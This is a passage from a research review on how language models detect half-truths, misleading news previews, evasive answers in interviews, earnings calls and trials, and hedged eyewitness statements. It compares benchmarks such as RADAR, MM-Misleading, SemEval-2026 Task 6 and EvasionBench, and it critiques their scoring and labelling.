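TRACER helped both programs tell half-truths from other claims, whereas many of the prompts in earlier experiments only made models flag more text as misleading. But only about half of the claims TRACER labelled half-true had that label in the dataset. Both underlying models are far behind the best models of December 2026.

Most of TRACER's benefit seems to come from writing out the implied conclusion. Macro-F1, the average F1 score across the three labels, was 59.4 for HiSS alone, 64.7 when TRACER added only the implied conclusion, and 65.7 with every stage. Using assumptions without the "what if this were false?" filter lowered the score to 61.7, because irrelevant assumptions led to false alarms.

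These scores depend on evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, whose writers had already found the missing facts. The dataset leaves out each article's ruling section, but the rest can still reveal the answer. For the utility claim, TRACER retrieved a sentence saying that trends were "not radically different" under the two presidents, which is close to a verdict. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) were stricter with their own PolitiFact data in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, telling annotators to remove both the ruling and any conclusion that repeated or followed from earlier material.

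### When the program has to find the evidence

The later paper by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) tests a harder version of the task. Their system, RADAR, retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 41,952 documents, and a model uses them to debate the claim in two roles. A "politician" makes the best case for the claim, and a "scientist" looks for missing context and weak support. After up to three rounds, a "judge" labels the claim true, half-true or false.

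With GPT-4o-mini and PolitiFact's full evidence, RADAR had an F1 score of 61.1 on half-truths, almost the same as the 61.5 that HiSS with TRACER scored on that model. RADAR's score fell to 56.5 when it had to retrieve its own evidence. Under those conditions, two other systems, FIRE and D2D, scored 34.1 and 39.7, and a version of RADAR without the debate scored 41.5. Tang and colleagues did not test TRACER with retrieved evidence.

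RADAR detected half-truths much better when it had more evidence. On a sample of 150 claims, its F1 score on half-truths rose from 41.8 with one retrieved passage to 54.8 with five and 61.5 with 20. These tests used a fixed collection of documents, whereas real evidence is scattered, changes over time and often conflicts. On AVeriTeC, a set of claims from many sources with evidence from the open web, RADAR scored only 23.8 on the label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, though the other systems tested scored lower.

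Web search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* concludes that models need curated context even when they can reason and search the web. That context was a summary of relevant PolitiFact articles, so a person had again found the missing fact first.

RADAR's debate also made it too critical of complete claims. Running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, RADAR labelled 45 of the 406 half-truths true, compared with 155 for FIRE, but it labelled 31 of the 93 true claims half-true, compared with 9 for FIRE. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scientist can sway the judge with minor objections. The judge's instructions may contribute to this, since they tell it to consider "common sense and universal human values" and the effect on families, neither of which shows whether a claim is complete.

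True claims are rare in this test because few claims in the dataset earned PolitiFact's top rating. If RADAR assessed 1,000 statements, 50 of them half-truths and the rest true and complete, then at the same rates it would flag 32 half-truths and about 317 complete statements, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

### Headlines that mislead without the article

Social media users often see a headline and a photograph without opening the article, which may contain facts the preview leaves out. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect when such a preview misleads. Their benchmark, MM-Misleading, released in January, contains 6,000 previews, half of them misleading.

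One headline reads "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". Shown only the headline and photograph, GPT-4.1 inferred that the army was keeping order, but the article describes a failed coup by part of the army.

To label each preview, GPT-4.1 wrote one interpretation from the preview and another from the article, then judged whether the article overturned the first interpretation or only added detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the process, and the researchers kept only the previews that both models labeled the same way. Human annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in the test set.

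The tested models were all open and received both the preview and the full article, so they did not have to search for anything. The table shows a selection of them. OMGuard is an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained to explain why a preview misleads, using the two interpretations as a guide.

| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Fair previews flagged | Accuracy | d′ |
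|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42% | 5% | 68% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 71% | 32% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 76% | 4% | 86% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, reasoning | 76% | 19% | 79% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on labels only | 75% | 7% | 84% | 2.2 |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% | 86% | 2.2 |

Reasoning made both sizes of Qwen worse at telling misleading previews from fair ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model treats harmless differences as signs of deception.

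The OMGuard paper also argues that training made the model better at telling misleading previews from others, but a model trained on labels alone has almost the same d′. OMGuard mainly flags more previews, whether or not they are misleading. If only one preview in 20 were misleading, 22% of OMGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 36% for the labels-only model.

The explanations were more useful for correcting headlines. Li and colleagues asked models to rewrite misleading headlines, adding at most three words. When the models received the explanation from the labelling stage, Qwen3-VL 235B fixed 90% of the headlines and OMGuard fixed 95%. When they had to detect and explain the problem themselves, the figures fell to 56% and 75%. In a further test, a model told only that the headline was misleading, not why, succeeded 17% of the time. Models therefore correct headlines much more often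 when they are told what is missing than when they are only warned that something is.

These success rates may be too high because they cover only headlines that GPT-5 had already fixed, and because the same process produced the original labels and evaluated the rewrites. Some previews mislead mainly because of the photograph, so changing the headline may not fix them.

### Comparing an article with other coverage

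When no fuller version of a story exists, other reports of the same event might show what the story leaves out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a system for this called OmiGraph. For each news post, OmiGraph retrieves similar articles from the previous three days. GPT-4o-mini then compares sentences from the post with sentences from the articles, identifies what the post omits and suggests why. OmiGraph links the sentences into a network, attaches the suggested motives to the links, and trains a classifier on the network to label posts real or fake.

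Wang and colleagues used 6,483 English posts, keeping 1,289 for testing, and 39,066 Chinese posts, keeping 11,233 for testing. Adding OmiGraph to a detector that used BERT, an older, much smaller language model, raised macro-F1 from 71.1 to 75.3 in English and from 78.5 to 84.1 in Chinese.

This gain probably does not come from finding missing facts. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw no other coverage and guessed what each English post had left out. Macro-F1 was still 73.4, or 74.2 when the prompt listed common kinds of omission. More than half of the improvement therefore required no outside evidence. The labels also record only whether a post was real or fake, so a system can score well by recognising fabrications.

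Wang and colleagues' own examples show how weak the comparison can be. One Chinese post described patients rushing to register at a Beijing hospital. The facts OmiGraph listed as omitted included a claim that an emergency doctor had made six consecutive calls on New Year's Eve, which may be true but has no clear connection to the hospital. For a genuine notice about a power company's equipment inspection, OmiGraph's output suggested that the writer had wanted to avoid worrying people about shortages. The prompt had described omissions as intentional, so the model supplied a motive even for a routine notice.

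*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, May 2026) presents a more direct method. For each post, the system, LCV, retrieves three articles from the previous week. For each sentence in the post, Llama 3.1 8B writes either a short phrase naming a fact that an article includes and the sentence omits, or a note that there is none. A classifier then uses these phrases to label the post real or fake.

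LCV's macro-F1 was 78.6 in English and 88.7 in Chinese, two to three points above OmiGraph's best results. Replacing the phrases with plain links reduced the English score to 75.7, and removing the other articles reduced it to 74.2. This suggests naming the missing fact helps, as it did with headlines.

Both papers have problems with their numbers, however. The LCV paper describes most of its comparison scores as coming from new runs, but its macro-F1 scores match OmiGraph's published ones to four decimal places, even for a method that supposedly used a different language model. LCV's English accuracy, 80.8%, is also higher than its F1 score for either label, when it should fall between the two. OmiGraph's English results include identical accuracy and F1 scores for two different detectors. The gains need replication before anyone relies on them.

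### Deciding which omissions matter

Every short text leaves things out. The English posts in LCV's test set average fewer than one and a half sentences, so they omit almost everything in the other coverage. LCV's prompt counts any absent fact as an omission, and the classifier has to learn which omissions matter from the real and fake labels. OmiGraph adds a supposed motive but doesn't separately test whether an omission is important.

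MM-Misleading has a clearer rule, which counts a preview as misleading only if the article overturns the reader's impression of what happened, who was responsible, or how serious it was. But the two labelling models disagreed on nearly 16% of previews, and the researchers discarded those. Scores on the remaining clear cases probably overstate how well a model would do on everyday news.

TRACER's rule is more general because it can apply to any claim with an implied conclusion, but the verdict depends on which conclusion the model infers. Someone who took the utility claim to mean only that households now pay more would find the Bush-era rates irrelevant. TRACER learned to infer conclusions from examples that a model had extracted from PolitiFact's rulings, so it tends to interpret claims as PolitiFact's writers do. Human reviewers judged 94 of 100 such conclusions plausible, but a conclusion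 only had to be consistent with the claim to count as plausible.

Whether a claim is a half-truth can also depend on when it is read. RADAR applied the label "half-true" to a claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did so in 2012, but readers who saw the claim after Russia's 2022 invasion might think he was responding to the war. The same sentence would have been complete in 2012. A model therefore needs information about when a claim appeared and who was likely to read it.

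Even people with the same information can disagree. One annotator thought the headline about Turkish soldiers was fair because the picture had already suggested a major military action.

Fact-checkers' labels also create problems. PolitiFact defines a "mostly false" claim as one that misleads by ignoring critical facts, but PolitiFact-Hidden counts such claims as false, so a model that correctly identifies the omission and answers "half-true" gets no credit. A "mostly true" claim that needs only a minor clarification counts as half-true. PolitiFact also uses "half true" for more than omissions. In *Half-truths fill the air*, Adair (2012) wrote that many campaign adverts contain some truth that has been "stretched or twisted".

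Researchers also disagree about whether a half-truth has to be deliberate. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as an intentional omission. Its example is a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which left out that the government would supply them. TRACER infers a conclusion and labels it the claim's "intent", but it has no evidence of what the speaker knew.

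## Recognising answers that avoid the question

A reader can show that an answer avoids the question, as Samuel Bronston's reply about Zurich did, by comparing the answer with the question. This may require some general knowledge, such as which country Zurich is in, but the reader does not need to know the fact that the speaker is hiding. A checker does need to find the omitted fact to show that a claim is a half-truth.

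Evasion is much easier to test than deception because researchers can ask people to label real answers from public transcripts, instead of telling volunteers to lie or treating a jury's verdict as proof of lying. They also have plenty of evasive answers to study. The website for *CLARITY*, SemEval's 2026 competition for programs that detect evasion, cites Peter Bull's 2003 finding that politicians gave clear answers to only 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for other people.

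### Three levels of clarity and nine types of reply

The competition used a taxonomy that its organisers had published in 2024. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the taxonomy first sorts replies into three classes. A clear reply answers the question and allows only one reading. A clear non-reply openly fails to answer. An ambivalent reply has the form of an answer but allows more than one reading. The taxonomy then divides these classes into nine types.

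Suppose a journalist asks a company's chairman, "Did the board know about the leak in March?"

| Class | Type | The chairman's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, it did." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "The engineers' report on it was on the agenda for our February meeting." |
| Ambivalent | General | "The board receives a lot of information about the plant." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "The safety committee knew." |
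| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The leak was serious, and our engineers did a superb job of fixing it." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "We're investing $40 million in the town this year." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't discuss what the board knew." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know. I joined in June." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the full board?" |

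Several of these replies are not evasive in any ordinary sense. The implicit reply gives the information but leaves the journalist to draw a small inference, and a chairman who doesn't know the answer can do little more than say so. An open refusal doesn't deceive anyone either. General, partial, deflecting and dodging replies are riskier because the journalist may leave believing that the chairman has answered.

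Real exchanges are harder to classify. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) discusses one from the West Memphis Three murder trials of 1994. The prosecutor asked Richard Ofshe, a defence witness and expert on police coercion, how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied, "No state has ever refused to accept me as an expert."

Ofshe's reply, taken as a whole, is a partial answer. But Thomas and colleagues' method splits a question with several parts and labels the reply to each part separately. His reply is explicit on the number of states but a dodge on the number of courts, because he never mentions courts. Another reader might think he meant that no court had refused him either, and would label his reply on courts implicit.

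The prosecutor asked again, "How many courts?" Ofshe then said that in one case a court had rejected a line of testimony that rested on his own. This reply is implicit because it suggests the answer is one but leaves open whether that case counts. By asking again, the prosecutor did what Chief Justice Burger thought Bronston's questioner should have done.

### The competition on White House interviews

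The public data for SemEval-2026 Task 6 consists of 3,756 question-answer pairs from 287 White House interview transcripts, according to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). The interviews date from 2006 to 2023 and cover four presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. ChatGPT split the multi-part questions, then three trained annotators, supervised by a political science expert, checked the splits and labelled the replies. In the training set, 59% of replies were ambivalent, 31% were clear and 10% were clear non-replies.

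Because these pairs were already public, the organisers ranked the teams on 237 new pairs from 43 interviews. Two annotators labelled each pair, and a program's label counted as correct if it matched either of theirs. This is a reasonable way to handle questions on which careful people disagree, but it makes the scores generous, because two of the three possible clarity labels counted as correct when the annotators disagreed.

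Most teams either prompted a large language model with the definitions and perhaps a few examples, or fine-tuned an encoder such as RoBERTa, a smaller kind of language model that labels text instead of writing a reply. The five best systems on clarity all relied mainly on prompted models, whereas about 14 teams that relied on encoders scored around 0.75. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a typical encoder, which scored 0.76 after its developers added training examples written by Gemini 3.

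*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) compared prompted models with encoders. An ensemble that combined the answers of several prompted models scored 80 out of 100 on judging clarity and 59 on identifying the type of reply, ahead of the team's own encoders. The gap was wider on reply type, where no system built only on encoders scored above 50.

The procedure mattered as much as the model. Sage (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without any examples and scored 0.74 on clarity. Kawada (2026), in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, scored 0.85 with the same model. Kawada listed the nine types in the prompt and asked the model how confident it was. When confidence was low, Kawada used further prompts to check the label. One asked whether reasonable readers could disagree about the meaning of a reply labelled clear, and another asked whether the first substantive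 sentence of a reply labelled ambivalent answered the question.

The winning team, TeleAI, started with the harder task. Its system first separated the three kinds of clear non-reply from everything else, then rechecked uncertain cases using definitions and examples of types that are easy to confuse. Next, it sorted the remaining replies into the other six types and converted each type into its clarity class. This works well because many mistakes about the type don't change the class. Labelling a dodge as a deflection, for example, still gives the correct class, "ambivalent".

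| System | Clarity | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| TeleAI, prompted in three stages | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 with checks on uncertain labels (Kawada) | 0.85 | not entered |
| Encoder that shortlists five types, then a prompted model | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Best result from encoders alone | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of prompted models (*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 without examples (Sage) | 0.74 | 0.50 |

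In the March 2026 version of their paper, Thomas and colleagues compared these scores with a fine-tuned Llama model that scored 0.68 on both tasks, so even the winner only matched it on types. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026) reports that Thomas and colleagues later revised the baselines to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for types. Six teams beat the revised baseline on clarity, and seven beat it on types.

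### Why ambivalent replies cause most errors

All of these scores are macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of the program's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of replies with that label that the program finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores. Kawada published a full breakdown for 308 of the public pairs, using the same method with the model GLM-4.7:

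| Correct label | Labelled clear | Labelled ambivalent | Labelled non-reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply (79) | 56 | 22 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Ambivalent (206) | 42 | 158 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Clear non-reply (23) | 1 | 4 | 18 | 0.75 |

The macro-F1 is 0.73 and the accuracy is 75%. A program that called every reply ambivalent would be 67% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be 0.27 because it would score zero on the other two labels. Without the extra checks, GLM-4.7 had a higher accuracy, 78%, but a lower macro-F1, 0.56, because it did badly on the rarer labels.

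Of the 76 errors in the table, 74 involve the ambivalent class. In 42 of them, the model credited the president with a clear answer to a question he had left open. These are the dangerous mistakes for someone relying on a model's summary, which would record an answer that nobody gave. Ambivalent replies still have the highest F1 score of the three classes because there are so many of them. The same 42 errors lower the score for clear replies far more, because there were only 79 clear replies. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports the same pattern on these pairs with a different system, which scored 0.87 on ambivalent replies and 0.70 on clear ones.

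People have trouble at the same boundary. Thomas and colleagues' annotators almost always agreed when telling clear replies from clear non-replies (a kappa of 0.97), but their agreement fell to 0.65 and 0.71 when one of the two classes was ambivalent. That class lies between the others and is defined by how many readings a reply allows, so one reader may notice a second meaning that another misses, as with Ofshe's remark about states. Some of the models' errors are therefore disagreements that rereading would not settle.

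GLM-4.7 flagged 81% of the unclear replies and 29% of the clear ones, a d′ of about 1.4, if every reply it did not call clear counts as a flag. Its flags were correct 89% of the time, far more often than the accusations of lying considered earlier. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, since about three-quarters of these replies were ambivalent or non-replies.

The nine types show more clearly what models miss. Tran and Dinh tested Grok 4 Fast, a reasoning model from xAI, on the same 308 pairs, using the label most annotators chose.

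| Type of reply | Share found (recall) | Labels that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 100% | 100% |
| Claims ignorance | 88% | 78% |
| Explicit | 80% | 66% |
| Declining to answer | 75% | 69% |
| Deflection | 52% | 22% |
| Implicit | 30% | 31% |
| General | 29% | 36% |
| Dodging | 19% | 83% |
| Partial | 17% | 10% |

The model recognised open failures to answer well, but it found fewer than one in five dodges, where the person only seemed to answer. It most often labelled the dodges it missed "implicit", meaning that it treated a reply that ignored the question as if it contained an answer. The creditors who heard Bronston's reply could easily have made the same mistake. Tran and Dinh suggest that step-by-step reasoning can extract too specific a meaning from vague political language, although switching on the model's reasoning mode improved its scores overall.

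GPT-5.2, Grok 4 Fast and GLM-4.7 are weaker than the best models of December 2026. A stronger model might well find more of the evasive answers, but disagreement among the annotators would limit its score on this data.

### Executives on earnings calls

On an earnings call, a company's executives present its results and answer questions from financial analysts. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, collected 22.7 million question-answer pairs from such calls and used them to build a much larger test of evasion. They sort answers into three levels. A direct answer addresses the core of the question. An intermediate answer gives related context but sidesteps what the analyst asked. A fully evasive answer ignores the question, refuses it or goes off topic. They first tried five levels, but people agreed too little on which level fit each answer.

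Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each independently labelled the 84,000 answers used for training. They disagreed on 16% of them, and in those cases both models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. Ma and colleagues then used the labelled answers to train Eva-4B, a small model based on Qwen3, and tested it on 1,000 answers labelled by human experts.

| Model | Fully evasive (F1) | Intermediate (F1) | Direct (F1) | Macro-F1 |
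|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 62.3 | 33.3 | 7.3 | 34.3 |

Ma and colleagues report that Eva-4B outperforms the larger models, but its lead over Gemini is only 0.3 points on 1,000 answers, which is too small to mean much. More importantly, training turned a nearly useless small model into one that matches much larger models on this task.

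The middle category was difficult to label here too. A second person labelled 100 of the test answers and agreed with the first on 89, a kappa of 0.835. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved intermediate answers. The kappa measures agreement between these two people, although Ma and colleagues at one point describe it as agreement between their labelling method and human annotators.

The high scores for fully evasive answers are less impressive than they look, because this level includes both open refusals and silent changes of subject. In one EvasionBench example of a refusal, an analyst asks for a preview of new products and the executive says he probably can't give much of one. In the White House interviews, Grok 4 Fast found most refusals of this kind but missed most dodges. EvasionBench doesn't score the two separately, so its models could have the same weakness.

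Eva-4B's most common mistake was to classify direct answers as intermediate, often because the executive had hedged. This accounted for 52% of its 152 errors, or about 79 answers, which is roughly a quarter of the direct answers in the test set. Direct answers made up a third of that set. The model also sometimes labelled evasive answers as direct because they were detailed, as when an analyst asked for a number and the executive listed specific actions instead.

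Unlike real calls, the test set contains equal numbers of answers at each level. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 11% of analysts' questions received no answer. Suppose a model reads 1,000 answers, of which 110 are non-answers and the rest are direct. Even if it flagged all 110 non-answers, it would also flag about 211 direct answers if it made this mistake as often as Eva-4B, and only about a third of its flags would be correct.

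### Grading models against other models

Using models to write labels is cheap, but it can make a test circular. Opus and Gemini helped write the labels that Eva-4B was trained on, and both were also tested. If the test had been scored against one model's labels, it would have measured how closely each system agreed with that model.

In Ma and colleagues' data, Opus labelled 53% of the 3,645 disputed answers direct, while GPT-5.2 labelled 57% of them intermediate. If Opus alone had supplied the answer key, GPT-5.2 would have lost marks for applying a different standard of directness, whether or not people agreed with that standard. These labelling preferences also affect models trained on the labels. A version of Eva-4B trained on Opus's labels alone for the disputed cases scored 80.6, slightly below a version trained without those cases and 4.3 points below the version trained on the majority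 vote.

Human labels on the test set remove the most obvious form of the problem, although only 100 of the 1,000 answers had a second human opinion. Majority voting by models is a weaker safeguard because models can share a mistake. Five or six of the leading models also mislabelled a third of the answers that Eva-4B got wrong. Ma and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that those answers are ambiguous, but a weakness common to all the models would produce the same result. Comparing how often people agree on those answers with how often they agree on the rest would help to separate the two explanations.

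### How an answer helps or harms a witness

People usually evade questions because a direct answer would harm their interests. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can recognise that harm. They collected 3,325 question-answer pairs from cross-examinations in the West Memphis Three, O. J. Simpson and Enron trials. Three annotators with linguistic expertise labelled about 800 turns, judging what each answer committed the witness to and whether that helped or hurt the witness's side.

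A helpful commitment scores 1, a neutral one 0.5, and a damaging one −1. An answer that makes no meaningful commitment scores −0.5. The method keeps benefits and penalties in separate totals and adjusts them for breaches of Grice's maxims, with Quantity folded into Quality. A helpful answer that is irrelevant, unclear or doubtful also earns a penalty, because listeners will trust it less. A damaging answer that is indirect or unclear recovers some benefit, because the harm is less obvious. A witness who contradicts an earlier answer incurs a further penalty based on all the benefit gained so far. The running balance is then

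balance = z(total benefit so far) − z(total penalty so far)

where z puts the two totals on the same scale.

Ofshe's statement that no state had refused him gets a benefit of 1. An annotator who thinks his silence about courts breaks a maxim would add a penalty of 1, which cancels the benefit. His later admission about the rejected testimony gets a penalty of 1 because it is damaging, though his roundabout wording could offset part of that. The weights are crude, since an admission that ruins a witness counts the same as a mildly awkward one. Zheng and colleagues accept that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

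The benefit and penalty scores do help predict who listeners think won an exchange. Used together, they correctly predicted 74.6% of the annotators' judgements. They also ranked exchanges better than any model that Zheng and colleagues asked to judge the winner directly. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.80 and the best model reached 0.68.

Zheng and colleagues then gave 12 models, or versions of models, the same instructions as the annotators. They included GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind the best models of December 2026. The table compares how well people agreed with each other and how well the models agreed with people. The first four rows cover the effect of an answer, and the last three cover breaches of the maxims.

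| Judgement | Between people | Models with people (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of commitment (kappa) | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit of the answer (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty for the answer (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance (correlation) | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Relation (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Manner (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Quality (kappa) | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models recognised irrelevant or unclear answers about as well as people did, but such answers were rare, so a model could agree with people on most answers by reporting none. The models were much worse at identifying whom an answer helped. In one example, a prosecutor asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once corrected one. GPT-4o identified the deflection but classified the answer as hurting her. The annotation scheme treats it as helping her, at least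 for the moment, because it implies a denial without stating one.

Larger models did better, but reasoning did not help. With reasoning, models' judgements of penalties agreed less with people's, by 0.10 on average, and there was no clear gain on the other measures of strategy. One model with reasoning first classed Ofshe's admission as damaging, but after several reversals it classed the answer as helpful to him because he was limiting the damage, which mistook an attempt to soften a bad answer for a good answer. Tran and Dinh found that reasoning improved the classification of evasive replies, so its value may depend on whether the task is to compare an answer with a question or to work out what the speaker gains.

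Witnesses gave all of this testimony in front of a jury. They also answer questions in depositions, where lawyers take sworn testimony before a trial. Ma and colleagues suggest that their three levels could also apply to depositions and political interviews, but they tested only earnings calls.

### Reasons for not answering

A correct evasion label shows that a reply doesn't supply the requested information. It doesn't show whether the reply is true or why the speaker gave it. Thomas and colleagues designed their taxonomy to describe clarity, not honesty, and they warn against using a program's labels as stand-alone evidence about a politician.

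Speakers sometimes have legal reasons for refusing to answer. A witness may have a right not to reveal what they told their lawyer, or a court may have ordered both sides to keep a document secret. Refusing can also be prudent. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that executives often avoid questions about products when competition is strong, and an executive who won't describe next year's range may only be protecting it from rivals. Other speakers don't know the answer. A chairman who doesn't know because he joined in June, and says so, is answering as honestly as he can, but the taxonomy still classes his answer as a clear non-reply.

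The question itself may be why an answer seems evasive. Political communication researchers have long argued that people equivocate when every direct answer would hurt them in some way, and this can happen to honest speakers too. Questions can also be confusing. In the Enron trial, a defence lawyer put a long account of other executives' supposed fraud to Andrew Fastow, the company's former finance chief, and ended by asking whether that was what he was suggesting. Fastow replied, "Are you asking me?" Thomas and colleagues' taxonomy would probably label this a request for clarification, while Zheng and colleagues treat it as an answer without a commitment, which they penalise. Fastow may have been stalling, or he may have wanted to know whether the lawyer was asking him a question.

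Counting evasive answers is a poor way to compare speakers. A president who faces harder questions than another will probably give fewer clear replies, even if both are equally candid. A fair comparison would need similar questions, put to people equally free to answer them.

Labelling an answer as unclear is more useful for deciding what to ask next than for judging whether the witness lied. If a model marks a clear answer as unclear, the result may be one unnecessary question, whereas a mistaken accusation of lying can do serious harm. An investigator who can still reach the witness can repeat the question, as the prosecutor did with Ofshe, and a reader who has only the transcript can record the point as unanswered.

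## Keeping or losing the speaker's hedges

Eva-4B often mistook a direct answer for a partly evasive one because the executive had hedged. Handling a hedge correctly involves three separate jobs. A reader has to spot it, work out how much doubt it expresses, and judge whether the speaker really feels that doubt or is using it for protection. The first job depends mostly on the words, but the other two depend on who is speaking and what they had the chance to know:

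| The speaker's words | Probably honest | Possibly self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't recall." | A clerk, about one invoice from six years ago | A manager, about handing over $5,000 in cash last month |
| "To the best of my knowledge, the valve was closed." | An engineer who has just read the valve's log | A director who told staff not to send him the log |
| "I think it was him." | A passer-by who glimpsed a stranger at dusk | A man who saw his own brother from two metres away |

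Context also changes how strong a hedge is. The engineer's statement is nearly a firm claim, while the director's gives the listener almost no information about the valve.

### How much doubt a hedge expresses

Spotting hedges is the easiest of the three jobs. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which reviews earlier work on hedge detection, notes that standard hedge words are reliable signs of uncertainty, although detection varies a lot with the type of text. Quantifying the doubt is harder. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

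Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models to turn another person's expressions of uncertainty into numbers. Seven gave numbers similar to people's. But the models' numbers also depended on whether the statement was true, much more than people's did. Someone who says that Geneva is "probably" the capital of Switzerland is as confident as someone who says the same of Bern, but a model that can correctly identify Bern as the capital may rate them differently.

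*Belief in the Machine* (2024) describes a related mistake. When a speaker said "I believe that p" and p was false, models such as GPT-4o often corrected the belief instead of acknowledging that the speaker held it. An investigator needs an accurate record of what a witness believed, even if the witness was wrong. These are old models, and newer ones may better distinguish what a speaker believes from what is true.

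### Reading eyewitness confidence

Police usually ask eyewitnesses to say in their own words how sure they are of an identification. This is the only kind of hedged testimony that researchers have studied closely with language models, because they can also ask witnesses to give their confidence as a number and compare it with their words.

Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton, in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* (2024), fine-tuned RoBERTa on statements from people who had picked someone out of a lineup in an experiment. The model classified each statement as low confidence (up to 25%), medium, or high (75% and above). On 4,541 statements from four other datasets, its category matched the witness's own numeric rating 71% of the time. When it separated only high confidence from the rest, it was right 83% of the time.

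No classifier can score perfectly, because witnesses use the same words differently. One may say "pretty confident" to mean 80% sure, and another to mean 60%. Greenspan and colleagues calculate that no classifier could have exceeded 85% on the largest dataset, and theirs scored 73%.

In the two larger datasets, about 85% of highly confident witnesses had picked the right person, and accuracy differed by more than 40 percentage points between the most and least confident groups. The confidence levels the model inferred from the witnesses' words predicted accuracy to within eight points of what the witnesses' own numerical ratings did. In the two smaller datasets, highly confident witnesses were only about 13 points more accurate than the others, so even a perfect reading of their words would not have helped much. All the lineups contained the culprit, so the results don't show how well the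 method would protect an innocent suspect when the culprit is absent.

The model also measures how vague a statement is. It gives each statement a probability of being low, medium or high confidence, and Greenspan and colleagues calculate the entropy of those three probabilities:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

H is 0 when the model is certain of the category and 1.58 when all three are equally likely. A statement ending "I am completely, 100% confident" scored 0.10. A statement from a witness who recognised nobody but added that it was "absolutely possible he's there" scored 1.52. Among highly confident witnesses, the vaguer ones were less often right. But the effect was small, and once the researchers allowed for the witness's own numerical confidence rating, it was barely significant in one dataset and absent in the other.

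Other evidence suggests that the exact words matter. *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson, 2022) found that witnesses' verbal statements helped predict whether they were right even when their numerical ratings were known. A file that records only "80% sure" therefore leaves out some evidence.

People are not very good at using this evidence. In an experiment in the thesis *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them*, evaluators of real identifications relied on how confident and quick the witness seemed, and did no better than chance. Another thesis, *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, found that text classifiers did at least as well as human evaluators, but overestimated accuracy when witnesses had received feedback after choosing. If an officer says "Good, that's our suspect", the witness may describe the choice more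 confidently, although their memory is no better. A model given only the later statement cannot correct for this.

Software might still help people judge such statements. Kelso (2024), in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, found that AI assistance helped people tell correct identifications from mistaken ones when the witness cited a feature or a clear recollection, but not when the witness said only that the face was familiar. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* summarises a related experiment with 1,010 participants. People tend to trust "I'm certain, I remember his eyes" less than "I'm certain, I remember him". Seeing an AI's estimate of the witness's accuracy removed this bias, but only among participants who considered the AI very useful.

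### When a hedge counts against a correct answer

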